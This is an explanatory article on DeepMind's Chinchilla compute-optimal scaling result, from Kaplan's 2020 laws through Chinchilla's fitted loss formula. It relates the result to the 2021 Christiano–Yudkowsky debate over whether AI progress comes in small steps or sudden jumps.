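# Chinchilla compute-optimal scaling and how it was read in the takeoff dispute

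## Scaling laws and the two views of takeoff

In March 2022, the AI company DeepMind presented Chinchilla, a large language model, which is a program that learns to predict text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues built it to test the suspicion that the biggest language models of the day were too large for the amount of text they had learned from, and that their developers had therefore used computing power inefficiently. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the test confirmed this. Six months earlier, two researchers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had argued at length over whether AI will improve in many small steps or in a few large jumps. The discovery that the whole industry had been training its models inefficiently looks like evidence on that question, but it is not obvious which side it supports.

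### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The model's size, N, is the number of its parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. In training, the model processes a large number of tokens, D, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Performance is usually measured by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39, and at one in three the loss would be about 1.10. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because the next word in a text isn't always predictable.

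Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run consumes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked it out for the transformer, the neural-network design behind most modern language models. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, another 4N. Each training token thus costs about 6N operations, and the whole run costs

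C ≈ 6 × N × D.

With compute fixed, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Suppose a laboratory has 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for training, so that N times D must equal 10²⁰. One billion parameters and 100 billion tokens would use all of it, as would ten billion parameters and ten billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, gives a real example. The three-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 was almost ten times the size of an older model, RoBERTa-Large, but both took roughly the same compute to train because RoBERTa-Large had processed far more text.

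A very small model soon stops benefiting from more text, while a very large model trained on little text falls far short of what it could have learned. Between these extremes, a model is compute-optimal if its combination of size and training tokens gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget. A model trained on fewer tokens than the optimum for its size is undertrained, and one trained on more is overtrained. Overtraining can still be reasonable if the developer wants a small model that is cheap to run.

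### OpenAI's 2020 recommendation

To find the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web pages. The loss followed simple power laws. These fitted formulas, which give the loss from parameters, tokens or compute, are called scaling laws. With ample text, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. When compute was split optimally, the loss was proportional to C^−0.050, where C is compute, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%.

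"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of training text as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should train a model about five times larger on about twice as much text. (Hoffmann and colleagues give these factors as 5.5 and 1.8.) After a second tenfold increase, the model would be nearly 30 times its original size, and the amount of text would be three and a half times the original.

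The reasoning behind this is less obvious than it looks. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, another pair of exponents in the 2020 results seems to favour text: the loss falls faster with added data (0.095) than with added parameters (0.076). But those exponents apply when only one of the two is scarce, and a laboratory on a budget is short of both. For that situation Kaplan and colleagues fitted a different curve,

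L = a / N^0.077 + b / S^0.76,

where L is the loss, S is the number of training steps, and a and b are constants. The exponent on steps is about ten times the exponent on size. Doubling the length of training removes some 40% of the loss attributable to short training, whereas doubling the model removes only 5% of the loss attributable to its size. Short training is therefore a cheap fault to repair, and a modest run repairs most of it. If one minimises the sum for a fixed product of N and S, the short-training part ends up at about a tenth of the size part. On these numbers a laboratory should stop while the loss is still some 10% above where it would settle, and put the savings into a larger model. "Big models may be more important than big data," Kaplan and colleagues concluded.

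Kaplan et al. also knew that their advice could not hold indefinitely. Because it called for training data to grow so slowly, the loss they predicted from compute would eventually fall below the minimum their own data law allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. The advice turned out to be wrong for other reasons too, at well under a trillion parameters.

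### The models that followed

OpenAI followed the recommendation when it trained GPT-3. It trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The GPT-3 paper cites the 2020 analysis as the reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". OpenAI had enough text to train on more tokens, since training used less than half of its 410 billion tokens of filtered web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

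Other developers enlarged the model but kept the training set at 300 billion tokens. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021), in *Jurassic-1*, described a model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs with 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. VentureBeat reported in *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* that it was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, described a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA model nearly twice Gopher's size. The model sizes and token counts in the table come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

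| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, NVIDIA | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |

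Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, was an exception because it was trained on even less text, 168 billion tokens.

The laboratories favored model size even more than the 2020 scaling law implied. Megatron-Turing NLG took about 2.7 times the compute of GPT-3. Applied to GPT-3, the 2020 exponents would have given roughly 360 billion parameters and 390 billion tokens for that increase. Microsoft and NVIDIA chose 530 billion parameters and slightly less text than OpenAI had used. It is hard to call this careless, since Smith and colleagues reported new records on several language benchmarks and larger models had kept performing better up to that point. The scores did not show how much better the model would have done with a different split of compute between parameters and data.

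### Gradualists and their critics

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, traces the dispute over its speed to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson expected the transition to take decades and Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. Christiano later defended a modified version of the gradualist view.

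Gradualists hold that progress before and during takeoff comes mostly in small steps that people can predict from existing trends. Christiano puts this in economic terms, predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world would therefore have time to notice and react to extraordinary growth before output first doubled within a year.

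Christiano's main reason for expecting a slow takeoff is that anyone who can build a remarkable machine could have built a slightly worse but still valuable one somewhat earlier. The historical record gives this some support. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for cases in which world output doubled over one period without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and the only apparent cases fall before 3000 BC. Christiano also argues that when many well-funded teams compete to improve the same thing, one of them will probably have already found any large, easy improvement. According to Alexander, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

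Yudkowsky holds the discontinuity view, that a few large and poorly predicted jumps matter most. He accepts that the history of a technology usually contains a smooth curve, but he doubts that the curve will measure anything people care about. He argues that no slightly worse atomic bomb came before the first one. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee with little consequence, then roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzee to human, and the result was language, mathematics and spacecraft. He expects AI that can improve AI to behave like a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 but keeps growing at 1.001. He also thinks regulation could keep middling systems out of the economy until it was too late for them to serve as a warning.

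Christiano and Yudkowsky come closest to a testable disagreement over the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build tools, so a large gain could lie unused until evolution happened to reach it. AI companies, he argues, are trying to make their systems useful and would not leave such a gain unused. Alexander compares evolution to a firm that designs excellent products for years without a sales department. Its sales leap once it opens one, but few firms would forget to have one. Yudkowsky grants that developers aim at generality in a way evolution did not, but he still takes the human case as proof that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities.

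By 2021 several rich companies were competing to build the best language model, so on the gradualist view a large improvement that required no new hardware should have been hard to miss. How hard depends on how mature one thinks the field was. Christiano attributed earlier surprises, such as the Go program AlphaGo, to a lack of interest and money, and expected fewer of them as investment grew. In 2021 he and Yudkowsky tried to agree on how big a jump in efficiency would count against his view.

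The dispute is also hard to settle with a scaling law because the law predicts loss, not ability. When the forecaster Matthew Barnett observed that the GPT models had roughly continued an older trend on a standard text-prediction benchmark, the writer Gwern Branwen replied that the trend could not be used to predict when a model would become useful. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly warned of their own curves that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Christiano responded that he would happily make gradualist predictions about revenue, jobs or any other benchmark if Yudkowsky would name the one he cared about.

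### Speed is not continuity

The labels "slow" and "fast" takeoff conflate speed with continuity. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by duration: decades or centuries for slow, months or years for moderate, and minutes to days for fast. Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff concerns the order of events, and a takeoff that meets it could be over within a few years. *Takeoff*, a chapter of a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, treats speed and continuity as separate factors.

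*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another essay on Alexander's blog, compares the distinction between continuous and slow progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still deadly. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to all of it, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Progress in that forecast is never abrupt, but most institutions would struggle to respond in time. Progress could also be discontinuous but slow, with a single sharp jump in method followed by years of little change. A jump in training efficiency is therefore relevant first to whether progress is continuous. It affects the speed of takeoff only if such jumps are frequent, or large enough to make later events happen sooner.

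### Compute-equivalent gain and algorithmic overhang

Comparing jumps requires a common unit. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain. To measure it, researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new method, using the same compute C for each. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to match the new method's performance. The gain is C′/C, so it is 5 if the old method would have needed five times the compute.

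The unit rightly makes small differences in loss look large. Under the 2020 law, loss falls as C^−0.050, so a new method that lowers the loss by 5% at the same compute has a gain of about 2.8, because the old method would need about 2.8 times the compute to reach the same loss.

Davidson and colleagues devised the measure for techniques added after training, and their definition assumes optimal training on both sides of the comparison. When the improvement is a better rule for optimal training, "the old method" has to mean training by the old rule. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) make that comparison for the move from the 2020 law to Chinchilla's in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and find that the compute saved depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also counts the move among the innovations whose value changes with scale. Because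 the gain varies in this way, a single figure for it is of little use unless the amount of compute is also given.

An algorithmic overhang is ability that existing hardware could deliver if developers used a better method that was within their reach. Some better algorithm presumably always exists, so without the condition that it be within reach, every moment in the history of computing would count as an overhang. Writers use the terminology inconsistently. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses that name for much the same idea, in which new algorithms use existing computers far more efficiently because the earlier ones were suboptimal. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software for them arrives. A commenter on the post *Prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang* complained that others used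 "hardware overhang" for the situation the post described, and *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends avoiding such terms or defining them at every use.

An overhang can end without a jump if developers find the better method piece by piece and use up the unused ability through a series of small improvements. That would fit the gradualist view. Gradualists would find it harder to explain a large part of the unused ability becoming available at once to laboratories that had been looking for exactly that kind of gain.

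## The 2021 Christiano–Yudkowsky exchange on how big a jump would count

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in chatroom conversations between September and November 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the logs almost unedited as *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. In late September they spent much of their time looking for an event that would favor one view over the other well before AI transformed the economy.

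Finding a bet was difficult because each thought his own view fitted the present world. Christiano offered to bet on any machine learning question Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky replied that if he named a trend, they would both extrapolate it and have nothing to bet on. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part, suggested choosing a basket of benchmarks and betting on how many would break from the trend linking model size to performance within two or three years. Yudkowsky accepted the principle but doubted that they could agree on what counts as a break. He also expected benchmark trends to hold for a while even if he was right, because researchers work to raise benchmark scores, which then stop reflecting real ability. Across technologies, though, he expected occasional upward breaks when someone found a new algorithm as important as the transformer.

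They first proposed economic signs. Yudkowsky said the world would look a little more like Christiano's if companies began spending more than $50 billion to train one model, and much more like it at $10 trillion. Christiano said it would count for Yudkowsky if an AI could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it stayed small. Yudkowsky also said that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis before AI-driven economic growth would count for his own side. Christiano put the chance of a proof before sustained world growth of 7% a year at about one in three, and later called it "not that surprising". This has partly happened. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as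 correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

Christiano thought jumps in performance might do more to settle the dispute, but he worried that they would come in applications nobody had been measuring. Yudkowsky would then interpret such a jump as a breakthrough, while Christiano would think the task had been too unimportant for anyone to work on before.

### Four times the compute, or a tenth of it

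On 22 September Christiano said that the size of jump that would surprise him was shrinking, and that in a few years even a factor of four from one clever innovation would be "very surprising". Two days later Yudkowsky asked what the factor of four measured. Christiano answered that he would be surprised "if a clever innovation does more good than spending 4x more compute". Such an innovation would have a compute-equivalent gain above 4, in the terms Davidson and colleagues introduced two years later.

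Christiano defined an innovation as an improvement that takes little work to find compared with all the work already done on the problem. Yudkowsky tested the definition with a hypothetical case in which a hundred startups have $10 billion between them and one finds a method ten times as efficient. Christiano said this would count, since the successful startup had done only a small part of the work. The criterion therefore concerns single ideas. He never denied that many small ideas could together save far more than a factor of four, and later called denying it "obviously insane".

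In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the log of a conversation from the same week, Carl Shulman, a researcher whose views are close to Christiano's, cited an OpenAI estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency improves fourfold in 32 months and tenfold in about four and a half years. Christiano was in effect betting that no single idea would soon deliver more than two and a half years of normal progress.

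When Yudkowsky asked how many years "a few" meant, Christiano gave no date. He came closest in December, when he wrote of being surprised "in a couple years". This vagueness matters for Chinchilla, which appeared only six months after the September conversation.

Christiano set a higher bar for the present. He would be surprised by a tenfold gain in machine translation, though not so surprised that probabilities stopped mattering. He would be more surprised if somebody matched the previous best result with a tenth of the compute. If DeepMind beat Google Brain, Google's other large AI laboratory, by a factor of ten in compute on translation within the next year, that would be "a significant strike" against his view. Yudkowsky objected that papers claim such savings all the time, usually over the best system from two years earlier. Christiano did not find those claims plausible for problems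 people care about, and he wanted comparisons with rivals working at the same time.

Matching an old result with a tenth of the compute is equivalent to producing a result that the old method would need ten times the compute to reach, if the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. But if the old method has stopped improving, no amount of compute will let it catch up, even though the new method might need almost as much compute as before to reach the old level. Yudkowsky thinks techniques reach a ceiling in this way, so an old method that could not catch up would surprise him less than a tenfold saving on an old result. Christiano agreed that the saving was much harder to achieve. He also expected the difference to matter less in future, because laboratories already training at the limit of their budgets could not afford to scale up a new method tenfold.

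Yudkowsky then imagined that in 2023 DeepMind released a translation program almost as good as a human, with a graph showing that it had passed the previous best methods using a twelfth of their training compute. Christiano asked how good Google's own translation would be by then, and whether the market for the product was large compared with the cost of developing it. He would be more surprised by a clean comparison of training compute on a benchmark other people had worked on than by a messy one. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would publish such data for expensive models. Without such data, Christiano would estimate how much a tenfold increase in model size normally improves performance and compare that with the new system's lead.

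### Why gains should shrink, and the transformer problem

Christiano expected jumps to get smaller because fields grow. He argued that a team that is large compared with everyone who came before can make an enormous improvement, but a small team can do so only by luck or unusual talent, and its chances fall as more people join the search. His examples were AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and the transformer. Small groups produced both, but he thought the transformer was a much smaller jump and expected later ones to be smaller still.

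In December, Christiano guessed that doubling the quality of a language model cost perhaps $10 million at the time, and that it would cost $100 million within a few years and, for important tasks, over $1 billion not long after that. He argued that companies spending that much have usually already tried any cheap trick that would give them a factor of four. He allowed that a startup would still sometimes spend $100 million and get a factor of four, but more and more rarely.

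Christiano had first assumed that the transformer would not pass the factor-of-four test. Then he looked at the translation results in the original paper, which compared it with recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time. He read them as showing a gain of about 100 times for English to German and about 10 times for English to French. He said this surprised him and was evidence against his view, though it was one data point among many.

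Although the figure favored his view, Yudkowsky advised having someone check it. A reader of the published log later did so using the paper's own table, and got results ranging from no gain to a gain of more than 300 times, depending on the calculation. He concluded that the paper offered poor support for the range of 10 to 100. So the best historical counterexample to Christiano's expectation has no agreed size, even though the relevant numbers are public. The table also doesn't show what happened at larger scales, where recurrent networks stopped benefiting from added parameters. Christiano and Gwern Branwen later argued over whether the transformer had ended a compute overhang.

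Yudkowsky expected more advances as big as the transformer. He did not think adding layers to existing models would be enough for general intelligence, and guessed that it would take at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four. He was less sure that anyone was looking for such insights, since researchers might prefer work with predictable results. His view therefore allowed large jumps in the next few years without requiring any, which made it hard for him to lose a bet on them.

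Yudkowsky and Christiano also counted past insights differently. Yudkowsky considered learning to train very deep networks one big insight. Christiano saw an accumulation of small ones, such as better activation functions, batch normalization and connections that skip layers, mostly developed in different places. Yudkowsky granted that this history did not clearly favor either of them. A test based on "one clever innovation" depends on this kind of judgment, and a jump is easiest to score when a single team makes a single change and measures its effect.

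### Kinks in the loss graphs

Shulman proposed the other measurable sign. On 21 September, the day before Christiano first mentioned a factor of four, Yudkowsky asked what would be evidence for his own view. Shulman answered with "huge kinks in loss graphs" on automated programming or on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. He added that the kinks must come from a local discovery with a much bigger impact than the transformer, not from more compute or data.

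Shulman and Yudkowsky did not quite agree on this sign. Yudkowsky was surprised by it because he had not thought Christiano would accept a bet on it, and he doubted that a sharp drop in loss required anything much bigger than the transformer. He accepted that such kinks were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but he declined to predict them for the next three years. He said only that they would become more likely as the world neared its end, when he expects general AI to arrive.

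Shulman's threshold is much higher than Christiano's. Under the 2020 scaling law, a gain equivalent to quadrupling compute lowers the loss by less than 7%. A hundredfold gain, the largest figure Christiano took from the transformer paper, would lower it by about a fifth. An innovation could therefore easily pass the factor-of-four test while changing a loss graph by an amount few people would call huge.

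Yudkowsky and Shulman also disagreed about how well a model's scores show how smart it will seem. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if GPT-4 scored on trend and yet seemed hardly smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman replied that people's impressions of how much sense a model makes had correlated well with its scores, and he expected this to continue. He was confident that the scaling laws, which had held over eight or nine factors of ten, would hold for the next couple, but not for another ten.

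### EfficientZero

The first test of these ideas came within weeks, in November, when Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky first wrote that the result, if true, seemed to directly falsify Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Branwen then estimated that the most comparable version of MuZero would need only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero. Christiano guessed that earlier methods had improved fourfold one year and twofold the next, which would make another fourfold improvement unremarkable in a small field.

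Holden Karnofsky, who had followed the exchange, asked whether Yudkowsky really thought a fourfold gain could refute Christiano. Yudkowsky answered that he had first imagined a gain of ten or a hundred times, and that a fourfold gain over two years was the standard pace of software improvement. He said a tenfold gain could drive the kind of jumpy progress he had in mind. Christiano noted that DeepMind had published similar results right after their discussion, so outsiders had not left it behind. Yudkowsky conceded him "a Bayes point", meaning a small amount of evidence.

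Yudkowsky's defense was that even if progress comes in sudden jumps, most weeks will pass without one. Christiano would then gain a little evidence regularly, and a jump every year or two would offset it in Yudkowsky's favor. This is sound as probability, and it means that neither man can settle the dispute with one case and that anyone judging it has to count the quiet periods as well as the jumps.

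Christiano's expectations depend heavily on how crowded a field is, as the discussion of Atari showed. He ranked several fields from least to most competitive: learning Atari from few frames, language modeling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modeling in 2021, and computer vision in 2021. He thought anything close to transformative AI would be far more competitive than all of these. He judged language modeling to be still a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry. A large jump in language modeling in 2021 or 2022 would trouble him more than one on Atari, but much less than the same jump in a field as big as he expects AI to become.

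### RETRO

A harder case came on 8 December 2021, when DeepMind (2021) announced a language model called RETRO, the Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer. DeepMind said the architecture takes less energy to train and makes a model's output easier to trace to its sources. RETRO searches a database of two trillion tokens for passages related to the text it is processing, so it can store fewer facts in its parameters. DeepMind reported that a 7-billion-parameter version predicted text about as well as GPT-3, with one twenty-fifth of the parameters and less than a tenth of the training compute.

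A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *DeepMind's Gopher more powerful than GPT-3* compared this figure with Christiano's factor of four. The reader noted that Christiano had been speaking of innovations several years away, but asked whether a tenfold saving was already more than he would have thought plausible. Christiano replied by quoting his September statement in full, including the words "in a few years". He said he was not surprised that looking up relevant text helps a model predict text, but had no firm prediction of how much it would help. He also expected a much smaller effect on practical tasks, because application developers already give the model the relevant information.

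One reader doubted the size of RETRO's gain, pointing out that its database contained near-copies of its test passages and that the improvement looked fairly modest on test sets without this problem. Christiano added the point to his reply. Another reader offered a different counterexample, DeBERTaV2, which had beaten Google's older T5 model on a set of language-understanding tests with an eighth of the parameters and a quarter of the compute. Christiano answered that T5 was not the right comparison, that the tests were too new for anyone to have optimized for them much, and that he had not claimed to be surprised by such gains yet.

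His point about timing is fair, since the September statement did concern later years, but it supports his view only until those years arrive. The point about practical tasks will still apply then, and it moves the test away from the loss, where compute savings are easiest to measure. If only practical tasks count, a tenfold gain on the loss can't settle the question until somebody tests the new model on those tasks.

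## The Chinchilla experiment and its result

A laboratory planning a very large model usually knows how many chips it will have and for how long, and it can train the model only once, so it has to choose the model's size before training starts. To base that choice on evidence from much smaller models, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code. They used these runs to estimate the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways, then trained one large model to test the answer.

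### Reading the optimum off the training runs

Developers gradually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. If training stops while the rate is still high, the model's loss is worse than it could have been on the same text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss was clearly worse when the schedule for lowering the rate was more than 25% longer than the training itself. They therefore trained each model size several times, with schedules of different lengths.

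One estimate used the whole course of each run. For every size from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, DeepMind trained four models, with the longest schedule 16 times the shortest. Each run gave a curve of loss against compute used so far. At 1,500 levels of compute, the researchers noted which run had the lowest loss, how large its model was and how many tokens it had been trained on. They fitted power laws to these points, which form the lower envelope of the curves, and found that the best model size and the best number of tokens both grow as C^0.50, where C is compute. All of these points came from the last 15% of a run, when the learning rate had nearly finished falling.

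Another estimate used only the final losses of finished models. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, on as many tokens as the budget allowed. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones were undertrained. The researchers fitted a parabola to each budget's losses plotted against model size, took its lowest point as the best size for that budget, and fitted a power law through the nine lowest points. The exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. This method yields fewer data points than the envelope, but the researchers considered those points more representative of fully trained models.

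The fixed-budget method has since become popular. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users. The paper also notes that the valley is not exactly a parabola, because the loss rises at different rates on its two sides. With noise-free data generated from DeepMind's published formula, the parabola misplaces the best size by a few percent. This error is the same at every budget, so it doesn't change the exponents as long as the sampled sizes are centered on the true optimum.

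DeepMind repeated the fixed-budget analysis on two other datasets. Both exponents were 0.50 on C4, a public collection of web pages. They were 0.53 for parameters and 0.47 for tokens on code from GitHub. The result therefore does not seem specific to MassiveText.

### The loss formula

For the remaining estimate, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

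The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability a little under one in five. A / N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, however long the model is trained. B / D^β is the extra loss from stopping after a limited amount of text. Theoretical results for simpler networks and for this type of training had suggested exponents of about one half. The fitted exponents are lower, so both kinds of extra loss shrink more slowly.

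In DeepMind's formula, doubling the model's size removes 21% of the loss due to its size, compared with 5% in the 2020 formula. Doubling the text removes 18% of the loss due to short training, compared with 40%. Short training is therefore no longer easy to make up for, so a laboratory can't leave fixing it until last.

To find the best split for a fixed budget, set C = 6ND and replace D with C / (6N). The loss then depends on N alone:

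L(N) = E + A × N^−α + B × (6N / C)^β.

As N grows, the middle term falls and the last term rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA × N^(−α−1) = βB × (6 / C)^β × N^(β−1).

Multiplying both sides by N and putting D back in place of C / (6N) leaves a simple condition:

αA / N^α = βB / D^β.

The left side measures how much the loss falls when parameters increase by 1%, and the right side does the same for tokens. At the optimum the two sides are equal, and moving compute between parameters and tokens doesn't lower the loss. Gopher is far from meeting this condition. With the published coefficients, its limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss and its limited training text adds about 0.25. The left side comes to 0.018 and the right side to 0.070, so if a small amount of compute had been shifted from parameters to text, the extra text would have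 lowered the loss about four times as much as the smaller size raised it.

Solving the condition for N and D gives the optimum as a function of compute:

N_opt = G × (C / 6)^a and D_opt = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^b,

where a = β / (α + β), b = α / (α + β) and G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β)).

The exponent for parameters depends on β, which belongs to the text term, because when β is large, extra text quickly removes the loss due to short training, and more of any new compute can go into parameters. When α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so parameters and tokens grow at the same rate.

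The numbers are sensitive to small errors in the fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered exponents of 0.3392 and 0.2849 from the Chinchilla paper's source files. With these exponents, a is 0.46, b is 0.54 and G is about 1.3. At Gopher's compute, which DeepMind counts as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the best model would have 40 billion parameters and be trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. With the rounded exponents printed in the Chinchilla paper, it would have about 32 billion parameters.

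The table sets the three estimates beside the recommendation of Kaplan and colleagues. The growth factors are calculated from the exponents.

| Estimate | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Growth of N and D with ten times the compute | Best size at Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 and 3.2 | 67 billion |
| Nine fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 and 3.2 | 63 billion |
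| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 and 3.5 | 40 billion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 and 1.9 | – |

The three estimates are not independent, because the formula was fitted to the same runs as the other two. But they differ from the 2020 law by much more than their own uncertainty. When the researchers repeatedly refitted the fixed-budget estimate on random samples of the data, the middle 80% of the parameter exponents ran from 0.46 to 0.53.

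DeepMind also tested the disagreement directly at a modest scale. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the predicted optimal size is 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 law and 2.86 billion using the envelope of training curves. It trained one model close to each size. The smaller model, trained on about 60 billion tokens compared with 35 billion for the larger one, finished with the lower loss.

### Where "20 tokens per parameter" comes from

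People usually remember the result as a rule that a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter. The exponents determine how fast parameters and tokens grow with compute, but the ratio between them also depends on the intercepts of the fitted lines. The table below gives this ratio, calculated from DeepMind's projections of how many tokens a model of a given size should be trained on.

| Parameters | Envelope of training curves | Nine fixed budgets | Fitted formula |
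|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 175 billion | 21 | 25 | 69 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

The rule matches the envelope estimate fairly well and the fixed-budget estimate roughly. The formula as DeepMind fitted it does not support the rule for large models, though Besiroglu and colleagues got a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter after correcting an error in the fit. For a model the size of GPT-3, the Chinchilla paper gives the optimum as 3.7 trillion tokens in a table and 4.2 trillion in the text. By either figure, GPT-3 was trained on less than a tenth of the optimal amount of text for its size.

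A single ratio can hold at every scale only if α and β are equal. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, show this by dividing the best number of tokens by the best number of parameters:

D_opt / N_opt = K × C^((α − β) / (α + β)),

where K is a constant. If the exponents are equal, compute drops out and the ratio is (B / A)^(1/α). For a ratio of 20 with exponents of about 0.35, B would have to be 2.85 times A. In DeepMind's published fit, A and B are almost the same and α is larger than β, so the ratio instead rises by about a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute.

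*Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. The rule doesn't account for the cost of running the model once people start using it.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The estimates put the best size for Gopher's compute between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Gopher has 280 billion. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end of the range because of the data they had and for computational efficiency. By their published formula, Chinchilla is still somewhat too large, but much less so than Gopher.

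Hoffmann and colleagues treat Chinchilla and Gopher as having used equal training compute. The approximation 6ND gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, a difference of 17%, but it leaves out some operations that DeepMind counted.

The published formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a fall of less than 3%, which looks small given how much better Chinchilla did on other tests. On actual text, Chinchilla did better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection that includes scientific papers, court opinions, code and books. Its error, measured in bits per byte of text, was between 3% and 16% lower, with the largest gain on old books from Project Gutenberg. Jurassic-1 beat Chinchilla on two parts, mathematics problems and chat logs from Ubuntu users. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that these comparisons may overstate Chinchilla's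 advantage, because it was trained on four times as much text as Gopher and is therefore more likely to have seen some of the test passages. They put more weight on question-answering tests.

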